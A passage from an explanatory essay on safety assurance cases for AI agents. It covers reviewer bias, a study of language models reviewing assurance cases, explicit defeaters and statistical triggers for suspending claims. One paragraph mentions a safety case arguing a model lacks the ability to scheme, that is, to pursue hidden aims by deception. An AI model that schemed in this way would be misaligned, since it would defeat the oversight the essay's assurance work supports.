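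Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, objected more broadly in 2011 that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead. A hospital that has already bought an agent and announced the launch date is clearly at risk of this bias.

### How people can challenge a case

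The usual reply to this criticism is independent challenge, which requires more than a formally independent reviewer. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave also criticised for failing to do its job properly. A useful reviewer needs time, access to the original evidence, and the power to delay the launch. Yu and colleagues describe how reviewers of long cases can end up checking the presentation instead of the argument, partly because the argument is so hard to find.

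Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. Four models reviewed four cases: one for an infusion pump, two for driving systems and one for messaging software. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of three kinds of instructions and four review criteria, for a total of 960 reviews. An assessor rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful they were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when given step-by-step instructions and an example. GPT-4o did worst, averaging 3.59 when given only a basic request.

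In the infusion pump case, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both correctly flagged the claim that the pump prevented overdoses as unsupported. Gemini also wrongly flagged a claim about underdoses as unsupported, apparently because the two claims had the same label in the original document. All four models sometimes missed unfinished claims. In nine of the twelve combinations of review criterion and instructions, their scores for the same cases agreed less than they would have by chance.

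These results don't measure how many real faults the models found, because there was no agreed list of faults to compare with. After two assessors agreed on guidelines, one of them rated all the reviews. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. For now, a model's list of possible faults is a sensible starting point for a human reviewer, but a model finding no faults is poor evidence that the case is sound. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) explores whether classifiers can also judge the defeaters that language models write.

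Explicit defeaters are another reply, because they give people a reason to record bad news. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this with a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent. A team of four worked on the case for 12 weeks. They hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims by deception, but they found objections to it that they couldn't answer.

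The team then limited the proposal to one group of developers and added more controls. Even so, they ended up making a smaller decision, whether to pay for further controls and evidence, instead of deciding whether to deploy. They were therefore not just confirming a decision they had already made. But the company was fictional and nobody had promised the agent to a customer, so the trial doesn't show that defeaters would survive commercial pressure.

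Barrett and colleagues also worry that AI can now produce a fluent assurance case that nobody understands. They suggest that the person who approves a system should have to defend the case without automated help and find the flaw in a plausible automated argument. That person would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. A medical director, for example, needs to know which laboratories a model can search, but may not need to know how it works internally. The team hasn't yet tried these exercises on decision-makers.

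Assurance cases can also change as operating data arrive. Suppose outside physicians check 500 of the lisinopril renewals against full medical histories and find six wrong. If the true error rate were 0.5%, they would find six or more only about 4% of the time, so the clinic should suspend the top claim and investigate. Before the data arrive, the clinic should choose how many errors will trigger a suspension. Otherwise, operating experience can give false reassurance, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did.

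### Published cases for agents

There appears to be no published assurance case for an agent in service at a named factory, hospital or enterprise. Companies may have written some and kept them private for commercial or security reasons. Utah has published its agreement with Doctronic and some results from the renewal pilot, but these don't amount to an assurance case. Google DeepMind's case concerns a model's abilities, not a particular workplace, and the robotics company is fictional. The government tender system is a real application, but its case doesn't cover an agent that can rewrite company records.

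A hospital that wanted to publish a case would also need information from its model supplier. Barrett and colleagues say that developers of the most advanced models don't currently provide safety cases that customers can build into their own. The hospital would have to support its claims about the model with its own tests and whatever the supplier chooses to disclose.
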